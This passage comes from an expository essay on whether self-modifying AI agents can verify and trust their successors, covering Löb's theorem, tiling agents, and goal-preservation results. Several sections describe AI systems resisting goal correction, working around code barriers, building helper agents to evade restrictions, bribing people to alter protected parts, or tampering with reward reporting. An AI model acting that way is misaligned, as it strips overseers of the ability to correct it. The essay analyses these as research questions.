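This objection is weaker than it looks. A program confined to a computer with fixed memory has a finite number of possible states, including those of every later version it could turn into on that computer, so an exhaustive search would cover all of its rewrites. If the program can obtain more hardware, the number of states has no fixed limit and exhaustive search fails, but some proofs still cover systems of every size. The proof about the filter, for instance, does not depend on how large the program behind it becomes.

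### The cost of checking finite systems

No algorithm solves an undecidable problem in every case, however long it runs. *design implement and verify* says that Rice's theorem "vanishes" for programs that fit in the universe. That is correct, because an algorithm for checking a finite system exists, but it may take far too long to be practical.

A neural network that takes a 1,000-bit input, roughly the length of a sentence, has 2^1000 possible inputs, or about 10^301. Nobody could check every one. Melo and colleagues call such a check decidable but intractable, and suggest that designers keep the number of possibilities closer to 2^80, or about 10^24. The number of possibilities also grows quickly when a system acts over many steps. Moser and colleagues show how to calculate an agent's exact expected score in a simple, fully specified environment by working through every possible history.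 With ten possible observations at each of 50 steps, there could be 10^50 histories.

Gumbau Mezquita uses chess to illustrate the same difficulty. Chess has a finite number of positions, which he puts at around 10^44, so a computer could in principle work out perfect play, but no existing computer comes close. He also argues that checking a single finite system is, for some specifications, PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, for instance as its square or cube. He says that if P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE, these cases have no method faster than exponential. That assumption excludes only polynomial-time methods, however, and some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The result also concerns the hardest specifications and does not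 show that a typical one is hard to check.

A proof can avoid most of this work because it does not have to go through the cases one by one. The induction for the filter has three steps, even if the program behind the filter has more possible states than there are atoms in the universe. Verification is hardest for systems that nobody designed with a proof in mind, such as trained neural networks, but even these have some structure that a checker can use. Melo and colleagues mention a method that divides a network's possible inputs into regions where the network behaves like a linear function, so that a checker can examine whole regions instead of single inputs.

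If checking remains slow, the system has to either wait for each result or run its new version unchecked in the meantime. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a fault could do harm before the checker finds it.

### What a cautious gate gives up

Yudkowsky's point that engineers choose designs they can understand also answers the argument from Rice's theorem. In his example, civil engineers cannot determine for every possible structure whether it will carry a 30-ton vehicle, but they only have to design one bridge that they can show will do so. They can also leave a safety margin, which lets them show that the bridge will carry at least 30 tons without calculating its exact limit.

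A gate that never accepts a bad change must also reject some good ones. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts a candidate only with a proof of improvement, as in the Gödel machine, misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list everything the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs in turn. But no computer can list all the real improvements, because that would require confirming that the program being replaced never succeeds, and that program might fail by running forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the computer's list would complete it, which is impossible. A similar argument applies to the permission rule, since no computer can list all the programs that never break it.

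Rejecting infinitely many safe programs may still be only a small limitation, because a rejected program can have an equivalent that is accepted. Suppose a gate accepts only programs whose output goes through the # filter. It rejects every unfiltered program, including infinitely many that would never emit a #. Adding the filter to one of these programs does not change its output, since there is no # to replace. Every safe behaviour is therefore available in a form that the gate accepts, and the only drawback is the time the filter takes.

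For other properties, such as halting, a sound check excludes some calculations that have the property, however they are written. A commenter on *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* explains that in programming languages such as Idris and Coq, a program that passes an automatic check of its types is certain to halt. But any language whose programs all halt must leave out some calculations that also always halt. One of these is to take a number n, run the nth program in the language on n, and add 1 to the result. This calculation differs from every program in the language on at least one input, so no rewritten version of it can pass the check.

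For the toy file assistant, a cautious gate might require every version to query the permission service before each protected action. It would reject version 1, which reuses a stored answer until the counter on the user's token changes, even though version 1 is faster and was correct under the company's original rules. A more permissive gate could accept version 1 based on a proof that the counter changes whenever a user loses a right, but delegated permission later made the assumption behind that proof false. The cautious gate would have kept the assistant slow under the old rules and prevented the unauthorised deletions when the rules changed.

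## Whether a system can trust a successor that reasons as it does

The guarantee for Milawa came from a separate, stronger theorem prover, which an agent that has to judge its successors alone does not have.

Suppose the file assistant takes an action only after finding a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. (A theory here is a set of axioms plus rules for deriving conclusions from them.) Replacing itself counts as an action. Version 0 is considering a faster version 1 that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It might reason as follows:

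1. Version 1 takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action version 1 takes is safe.

Version 0 can establish line 1 by reading version 1's code. The difficulty is line 2, which the people who built version 0 relied on themselves. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that takes an action proposed by an untrusted "suggester" only if the proposal comes with a valid proof that the action is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can conclude that this agent never does worse than its fallback, but the agent cannot use T to reach the same conclusion about a successor built the same way. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle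 in a 2013 paper.

Version 0 would not need line 2 if it could work out all of version 1's decisions beforehand and prove each one safe. But then version 1 could hardly be much cleverer than version 0. Over a long series of improvements, version 0 would also have to understand version 1,000,000, whose design might be far beyond its comprehension. Version 0 therefore needs a general reason to expect that a careful successor will build careful successors.

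### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T can also prove outright.

The proof uses three facts, which hold for any standard theory that includes basic arithmetic:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ.
- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

It also uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ". A sentence can refer to itself in this way for much the same reason that a program can contain its own description. T can then reason as follows:

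```
1.  L → (□L → φ)        from the definition of L
2.  □L → □(□L → φ)      T proves line 1, so the first two facts apply
3.  □L → (□□L → □φ)     from line 2, by the second fact
4.  □L → □□L            the third fact
5.  □L → □φ             from lines 3 and 4
6.  □φ → φ              the assumption
7.  □L → φ              from lines 5 and 6
8.  L                   L is equivalent to line 7
9.  □L                  T has just proved L
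10. φ                   from lines 7 and 9
```

Let φ be "deleting the shared folder without permission is safe". If T included line 2 of the assistant's argument for every action, it would prove this φ too, and the assistant would be free to delete the folder. If T included the inference for every statement, φ could be "0 = 1", and T would contradict itself. So no consistent theory of this kind can adopt this inference about its own proofs for every statement.

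Everything T proves may still be true, and people may have good reasons to think so, even though T cannot derive this.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the three facts hold not only in arithmetic but also, as principles, in the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once they also allow self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacement logics designed to avoid this.

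### The danger of too much trust

Fallenstein and Soares give an informal example, which they call the procrastination paradox, in which trusting a successor leads to failure. An agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The agent reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

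The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox for an agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent cannot prove that its later self's arguments are sound, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. The obstacle therefore blocks some bad decisions as well as the harmless rewrites, and a good repair has to permit the rewrites without bringing the paradox back.

### Spending trust one level at a time

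The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC. Let T1 be T0 plus the axioms "if T0 proves it, it is true", one for each statement. Build T2 from T1 in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent a theory from having these axioms about a weaker one, so an agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6.

Trust then shrinks with every generation. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, an agent that starts with T7 can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T0. Each successor can also prove less than its parent. For instance, T1 proves that T0 is consistent, which T0 itself cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because the first successor must use a specific lower level, and every descending sequence of such levels is finite.

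An anonymous reviewer suggested that agents could begin with as many levels as they need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that this helps "in a sense" but does not address the underlying problem. He said that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning fail when a reasoner considers itself, and were not worried about having to pick a big number. The reviewer seems right about the engineering, since an agent that started at level one trillion would be unlikely to run out of levels. But it could still never vouch for an equal, such as an exact copy of itself.

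### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless chain of theories in which each trusts the next. The obvious attempt gives T0 the axioms "if T1 proves a statement, that statement is true", gives T1 the same axioms about T2, and so on. No theory in this chain has an axiom that it trusts itself. But T0 can show that any proof in T0 becomes a proof in T1 by adding 1 to every index. So if T0 proves an ordinary statement about the world, T1 proves it too, and by T0's axioms the statement is true. T0 therefore trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

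Under the repair, a system using theory number n trusts the next theory only if n does not encode a proof that set theory contradicts itself. For any particular n, a finite calculation confirms that this condition holds. But these theories are too weak to prove that it holds for every n, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. The index-shifting argument needs the condition for every n, so it fails, and trust can pass down the chain indefinitely.

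The drawback is that T0 proves that set theory is inconsistent, which almost all mathematicians think is false. T0 can show that if the condition always held, T0 could trust itself. By Löb's theorem, T0 therefore proves that the condition fails somewhere, which implies that set theory is inconsistent. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, reports that the chain (nicknamed Marcello's waterfall) also leads to procrastination, but that a modified version avoids this.

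Fallenstein and Soares describe a better chain, in which every theory proves only true statements. Each theory trusts the next, but only about statements of the form "at every time t, X holds", where a computer can check X for any given t. If the file assistant's environment is computable, its permission rule has this form, since it states that at every time t, the assistant has not yet taken a protected action without permission. "Somebody will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no finite amount of waiting can prove it false. The restriction therefore suits prohibitions much better than open-ended goals. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a total of future rewards, provided that later rewards count for less.

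All these agents have to keep changing, because an agent using theory n can trust theory n + 1 but not theory n itself. An agent that examined its own code could approve a slightly different successor but could not approve staying as it was. *Vingean Reflection* calls the extreme case the "AI suicide problem", in which an agent with a strict safety rule may prefer to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe in the future.

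### Trust over an unknown number of steps

Parametric polymorphism, which researchers later renamed model polymorphism, lets an agent keep the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper presents it too. The theory gains a new symbol K, which stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes which one. It also gains this principle:

*If K is greater than 0, then whatever this theory proves about K is true of K − 1.*

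Induction shows that the theory is consistent for any value of K. If K is 0, the principle imposes no requirement. If K can be n, then everything the theory proves is true of n, so the principle also holds when K is n + 1.

The agent now acts only on a proof that its action will keep things safe for K steps. It considers a successor with the same theory and the same rule. When the successor proves its own action safe for K steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for K − 1 steps. The parent's action adds one step, which brings the total to the K steps its rule requires. Outside observers know that K could be any number, so they can conclude that the system stays safe for any number of steps.

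In exchange, the agent has to reason about a horizon of unknown length, and nobody has a natural account of what K would mean to a real agent. The subtraction also restricts the agent's trust in other agents. *Vingean Reflection* notes that the agent can trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about what to do now.

### An implementation in a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented this kind of trust in HOL4. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If no update may alter the replacement mechanism, the mechanism needs to be verified only once, as with the fixed gate g. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to allow updates to the mechanism, including its proof checker.

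Researchers built a copy of HOL's logic inside HOL and proved statements of the form "if the inner logic proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem implies that the outer logic must assume something the inner one does not. Here the extra assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the standard operations of set theory. If the inner logic assumes one such cardinal, the outer logic must assume two, and so on. This resembles the shrinking tower of theories.

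To get past it, Fallenstein and Kumar leave the number of cardinals as a variable, t. Let C(t) be "t nested cardinals of this kind exist", and let Safe(t, v) be "version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates". Version 0 installs version v only if it has a proof of this requirement:

*For every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v).*

The argument that version 0 is safe then runs as follows:

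1. The inner logic has proved the requirement for v.
2. Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem implies that, for every t, if C(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).
3. This is true of every v that version 0 can install. If v is safe for t updates, then version 0 is safe for t + 1, counting the installation of v.
4. So for every t, if C(t + 1), then Safe(t + 1, version 0).

Verifying version 0 directly covers the case of zero updates, so version 0 meets the requirement it imposes on its successors. The argument can start again from any successor with a mechanism of this kind. Each installation uses up one cardinal and one update, so the losses cancel. The argument still assumes C(t) for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity, is more than enough to guarantee this. Mathematicians do use such assumptions, but cannot prove them from ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

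The work exposed problems that the theory had not predicted. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says that the most important ones came from the way HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object. But Fallenstein and Kumar did not build a self-replacing operating system. An external reviewer said they did not seem to have a working checker inside HOL for the proofs such a system would need. Soares agreed with the review and reported that the follow-on project had been slow because HOL needed further development.

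*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates changeable gates in a running system, a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) with a gate between each level and the next. A user can change the rules at one level only with a proof, and can change a gate's policy only through the gate one level up. For example, the system accepted a change that made `(2 3 4)` mean 2 × 3 × 4, because it preserved existing behaviour, but refused one that would have doubled every numerical result. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean checks the proofs from outside the tower, so the tower never has to prove that its own logic can be trusted. Amin lists the theory of repeated self-trust among the open questions.

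### A small result that works

The 2017 forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to a puzzle. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y, whose code it is given, as its successor. X is a "winner" if it accepts the chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a "loser". Accepting the chocolate represents the designated property. X can also consult an oracle that reports whether Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers, proves a given statement.

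Some winners are easy to write but too strict. One takes the chocolate and refuses every successor. Another accepts only exact copies of itself. A third accepts a successor Y only if PA proves that Y is a winner, and Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting itself.

A more relaxed rule is for X to accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X would clearly accept itself. Unfortunately, it would accept every other program too. Call the quoted statement S:

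1. If PA proves S, then X accepts Y, by X's rule.
2. If X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner, by the definition of a winner.
3. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA proves "□S → S".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, and X accepts Y.

Y could be any program, including one that refuses chocolate, so X is a loser.

The rule that works counts generations. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, and so on. X takes the chocolate, and its rule for successors is:

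*Accept Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't lose within n steps.*

X is a winner, assuming that whatever PA proves is true. X takes the chocolate, so it can't lose within one step. Therefore no Y that it accepts can lose within one step. So X can't lose within two steps, and neither can any Y that it accepts. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

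X accepts every program that PA proves is a winner. It also accepts an exact copy of itself, because the condition then requires only that X do as well as X. The earlier trap no longer works. If X accepts Y and X can't lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n steps, but S would need Y to last as long as X.

X proves that a successor is at least as good as itself, but never that X is a winner. People outside the system supply the belief that PA is reliable. The starting version is therefore very important. A program with this rule that refused chocolate from the beginning could still accept a copy of itself, since the copy would be no worse.

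A reader of the post proposed instead that X accept Y only if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts no successor that X would refuse. This rule prevents the tests for accepting successors from becoming laxer over time, which was Bukatin's worry. But it also prevents a later version from ever accepting a good successor that the original would have refused.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) solves the same puzzle in another way. Its program requires a proof that the successor takes the chocolate and that, whenever the successor accepts another program, a proof will exist that this new program is good in the same sense. The program can prove this about itself because it accepts only programs that come with such a proof. But it rejects a successor that requires only a proof that such a proof exists, even though anyone who trusts the theory would consider that just as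 good. The post calls the method brittle because the program still has no general trust in its theory.

### Notebooks and copies

The same difficulty affects how an agent uses its own past work. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that runs short of memory and writes its theorems in a notebook. A week later it reads that φ is a theorem. It can conclude that it once proved φ, but it cannot infer φ without line 2 of the assistant's argument, so it would have to prove φ again. It faces a similar difficulty if it sees an exact copy of itself solve a hard problem and wants to save time by doing the same thing.

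The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that an agent could act on "φ is provable", or "it is provable that φ is provable", as it would on φ, without adding φ to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem, but *Vingean Reflection* reports that it doesn't solve the problem of imitating a copy or the original Löbian obstacle. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes self-modification easier by letting the successor think but not act. In practice, the machine might be allowed to rewrite only some parts of its code. This resembles a protected gate, which may be enough for many purposes.

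### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Every real proof has a trusted base that may contain errors. If engineers already accept that risk, it may seem excessive to worry that an agent cannot prove that its own logic is sound.

In his announcement of the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky replies that the aim is to make perhaps a billion changes in a row with no significant independent chance of disaster at each one, rather than to achieve certainty. A test with a small independent chance of missing a fatal flaw at each change will probably miss one eventually. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, but a false axiom is a single mistake shared by the whole series, not a separate risk at each change.

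Proof is of interest because it could keep each rewrite from bringing a separate chance of failure. The agent can't simply assume its own soundness. Löb's theorem implies that adding this assumption to its theory would make the theory inconsistent, which is far worse than a small risk of error. But avoiding repeated risk through proof depends heavily on the axioms being true and the specification being complete. If the specification has a gap like IronFleet's, each rewrite still brings a separate chance of failure.

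In the discussion below the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed controlling the risk without proofs. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures the quality of the system. A catastrophe occurs exactly when the number reaches 0, and the number then stays there. If no change lowers the expected value of this number, a system that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it makes. Fallenstein replied that this seemed to restate the goal, because it gives no way to find such a measure or keep its expected value from falling. Steinhardt thought the restatement was still useful, since it suggests that an agent should take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks.

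Some of the reviewers whom Soares answered objected more broadly. They expected practical AI systems to rely on heuristics and probabilities, and said that people seem to trust their own reasoning without running into Löb's theorem. Soares agreed that advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic and that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem. But he argued that a heuristic is unlikely to work well if it approximates a method that fails. His argument has some support, since Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaced proofs with probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

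A later approach, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. A comment below *Working through a small tiling result* explains that such a reasoner gradually comes to expect its future probabilities to agree with its current ones. This is a form of self-trust, but the guarantee holds only in the long run and allows a finite number of serious errors. It may therefore be inadequate for a system that could not recover from one bad rewrite.

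Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also left open how agents that maximise expected utility could approve successors like themselves. Soares thought he and the reviewers disagreed less about logic than about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI serve human interests without a principled understanding of its reasoning. Compared with the reviewers, he also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI arrives first.

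## Whether an agent would choose to keep its goals

An agent that cannot prove its successor safe may still have a strong reason to choose that successor carefully. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently capable system will protect its own goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would destroy what it now values. Because the agent judges that outcome by its present goal, it has a reason to refuse the change.

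Omohundro doubted that designers could stop such a system from modifying itself. If designers put barriers around its code, a capable agent would treat the barriers as problems to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might build a second agent to do the modified computations, or add a layer of software that it could edit freely. He advised designers to accept that these systems will improve themselves and to make sure the systems behave well when they do.

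He allowed some exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. A goal might refer to its own stored text, or take up so much memory that the agent deletes the parts it never expects to use. An agent might also gain by visibly changing its goal. If it faces blackmail, for instance, it could make itself hate giving in, so that nobody bothers to threaten it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. In the last two cases, the agent gives up part of its goal to serve the goal it has now.

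### Three ways to value the future

Omohundro's argument needs an agent that foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either part is missing. In their model, an agent acts in the world at each step and also chooses the goal or policy (decision rule) it will have at the next step. A goal is a utility function u, which scores each step between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The agent picks the action with the highest value Q, which it can calculate in three ways:

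```
Hedonistic:  Q = E[ u_new + γ × V(old policy) ]
Ignorant:    Q = E[ u_old + γ × V(old policy) ]
Realistic:   Q = E[ u_old + γ × V(new policy) ]
```

E is the expected value. The first term is the score for the coming step under the agent's goal before the change (u_old) or after it (u_new). V is the value of all later steps if the agent follows the policy in brackets. The ignorant and realistic agents score those later steps by u_old as well, while the hedonistic agent scores each one by the goal it will have at that step.

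Suppose the file assistant has two steps left and γ is 0.9. Its goal gives 0.8 for a step of useful work and 0 for an idle step. It will work during the first step in any case, but it can also replace its goal with one that gives 1 whatever happens. With that goal it would have no reason to work and would idle through the second step.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing the goal | Choice |
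|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because the new one gives higher scores. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep working after any change to itself, so it is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent recognizes that a damaging change would stop it from working and counts this as a loss.

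Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold generally. For a hedonistic agent, adopting the goal that always gives 1 is an optimal choice in every situation. At worst, it becomes an agent that cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score. If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal under its original goal, so is every later policy in the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof is by induction. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so a successor that would choose worse after any of them has a lower expected score. An optimal policy therefore never picks such a successor.

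Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. Their realistic agent may break ties in any way, and the changes it makes will still be harmless when judged by its original goal.

The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each modification will do. It also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, which excludes cases where a blackmailer responds to its goals.

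Even where the theorem applies, designers may not like the result. If they gave the agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct that goal. If they meant it to refine its goal by learning, it will prefer to stop learning and keep the goal it has. The theorem is also consistent with a chess-playing agent tampering with the program that reports who won, since that leaves the agent's goal unchanged.

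### How small errors of judgement can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect optimisation and considered an agent whose choices may be worse than the best available by up to a small amount ε. If the agent can't modify itself, its expected future score is never more than ε below the best possible, however long it runs, but the shortfall may grow if it can modify itself.

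The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The first version of the agent may therefore accept any loss that satisfies

```
γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε,   or equivalently   δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1)
```

This limit grows exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the highest score the agent could get from that point on. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, that maximum is 10, and the limit reaches it after 66 steps.

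A single careless choice at the start could cause such a collapse. It could install a successor that works well for 66 steps and then never does anything useful again, because the first version gives almost no weight to what happens from step 67 on. Tětek and colleagues accept that this is not a problem if the discounting reflects what people value. It becomes serious if designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

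Other kinds of error do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also considered perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong goal, wrong beliefs or a discount factor that is too low. With γ at 0.9, an error of up to 0.01 per step in the goal reduces the agent's utility by at most 0.2 out of 10, and an error of up to 0.01 in its probabilities reduces it by at most about 1.65. These limits are the same at every step, with or without self-modification, because the agent never chooses a successor that looks worse by its own standards. It passes on its mistake unchanged, which prevents drift but also preserves a slightly wrong goal.

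All these figures are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself without restriction and that nobody corrects. A typical agent might do much better. But an agent that knows it makes mistakes would not necessarily do better, because its reasoning about those mistakes could be wrong by just as much.

### Keeping a way of deciding

An agent can keep its goal and still want to change how it makes decisions. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a person who would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying just costs $10, so an agent that decides in the usual way refuses. Given the chance before the toss, that agent would rewrite itself into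 one that pays. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because the being responds to the agent's policy as well as its actions.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. These agents pay the $10. In the paper, a set of properties tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones, meaning that the earlier versions would not prefer to modify the later ones if they could. Because the agents weigh probabilities instead of looking for proofs, they avoid the Löbian obstacle.

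One form of the theory chooses a complete policy at the outset. Demski and colleagues easily proved that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as only its behaviour affects how well it does. But it makes only one real decision, so it has no later decisions to trust. A more realistic form chooses one action at a time. It has to compare two options: forcing a particular later action by self-modification, or leaving that choice to its later self. Demski and colleagues proved that it never strictly prefers to force the action, under five assumptions:

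- Fairness: forcing an action has the same value as choosing it freely. If the world rewarded programs for being written in Python, a program in C++ would have a reason to rewrite itself.
- Limited modification: each modification fixes the response to one observation and cannot trigger further modifications. Without some such limit, an agent may face permanent changes whose full effects it can never observe.
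- Knowledge of the procedure: the agent knows that it will go on using the same decision rule, though not what it will choose. Otherwise it has no grounds for leaving the choice open.
- Coordination: the later action that looks best on its own is also the best partner for the present action.
- Faith in later choices: the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best specific action would. If it knew that forcing some action was worth 7 but expected only 6 from its own later judgement, it would force the action.

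An agent can fail to coordinate its own choices, as in a game with two buttons. The agent presses red or green, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, red has the higher expected payoff in each round. It can therefore get stuck on red, and would gain by turning itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

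Faith in later choices is the hardest assumption to accept. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This comes close to requiring logical omniscience, knowing everything that follows from what one believes. The theory also relies on a coherent prior, a consistent set of probabilities the agent holds before seeing any evidence. An agent with limited time to think starts with almost arbitrary probabilities, so the commitments it would have made at the start may be bad. Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as sketches and hope to replace both assumptions.

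### Learning to trust one's own choices

Logical induction, which refines probabilities for mathematical statements over time, seems a natural replacement. An agent built on it provably comes to expect that, over a fixed number of steps, its own choices will do at least as well as those of any rival procedure that runs quickly. But the proof covers only rivals that don't observe their surroundings or depend on the agent's own probabilities. The agent is therefore compared only with successors whose actions it could work out in advance, and a useful successor would rarely be that predictable.

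The proof also assumes that the agent can judge its prospects accurately after several steps of unusual behaviour. This is doubtful, since an agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and a new rewrite is untried. Extending the result to long periods is even harder, because an agent may have a small doubt about each of its future decisions. These doubts could keep it from starting a plan that it is sure would work if followed, just as a swimmer who is sure that steady swimming would bring her to a distant island may stay on the beach because she doubts that she would keep going at every stroke.

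*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on Demski and colleagues' theorem. The paper shows that if the agent's faith in its later choices is wrong by up to ε, it overvalues self-modification by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof do not magnify the error. It then describes an agent that learns from experience and proves that the average error shrinks to zero.

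This agent still considers only modifications that each fix one response. The main version of the result also requires that the agent's present choice carry no information about its later one. Suppose option A scores 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does later, and option B scores 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whatever the agent does later. But if the agent expects to take the worse later action after choosing A and the better one after choosing B, it will expect 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, and choose B.

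The agent can avoid this requirement by committing to try every combination of actions repeatedly, but less and less often. It never has to carry out an irreversible rewrite, because it can test the forced action by choosing it freely. This is a real advance on assuming omniscience, but the result still allows occasional serious errors, as the long-run guarantee for logical induction does. The average error can shrink to zero even if the agent makes bad mistakes at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

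### Goals that are inconsistent or meant to change

All these arguments assume an agent with a consistent goal. Omohundro's talk gave an example of inconsistent preferences. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money on every trip. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove such circular preferences in themselves.

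Lucassen and colleagues looked for this tendency in language models in 2024. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the strategy game Dominion, and searched the answers for circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo. When they showed GPT-4 a circular preference and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences, it chose to remove the circularity every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept its circular preferences.

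The researchers were concerned that a capable agent, which must learn to re-examine plans that are not working, might eventually re-examine the aims behind them. In another of their experiments, on quadratic equations, GPT-4 became more likely to say that it should change its method shortly before it did so, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. This is weak evidence about goals, because both models are now old and revising a ranking of cards is very different from abandoning a goal.

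Circular preferences do create a difficulty for Omohundro's argument. An agent can break the circle of three cities by dropping any one of the three preferences, but each choice puts a different city at the top, and the original preferences don't determine which one to drop. An agent that makes its goal consistent in order to protect it may therefore change the goal.

Goertzel accepts that goals will change and tries to control how fast. He proposes giving an AI a metagoal, a goal about its goals, which tells it to make each change smaller than the one before:

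```
d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)),   with c < 1
```

G(t) is the system's goal at time t, N is the interval between comparisons, and d measures how far apart two goals are. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.5, all the changes add up to less than 2, however long the system runs. If c is 0.99, they could add up to nearly 100.

Goertzel does not expect a real system to follow the rule this closely. Random disturbances would keep altering the goal, so he thinks the changes would settle at a small, steady size instead of shrinking to zero. The goal could then drift far from the original, because the rule compares each goal only with recent ones.

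In more flexible versions, the system may also revise the metagoal and the measure of distance, subject to the same shrinking rule. Goertzel prefers this to making some parts permanent, because he thinks an advanced AI could persuade or bribe people to alter those parts. He lists several ways the method might fail. For example, the system may put too little effort into the metagoal, a rare shock may undo years of gradual settling, or the distance measure may miss the differences that matter. He only outlines his proofs, and says he is looking for a way to bias a system's development, not to guarantee an outcome.
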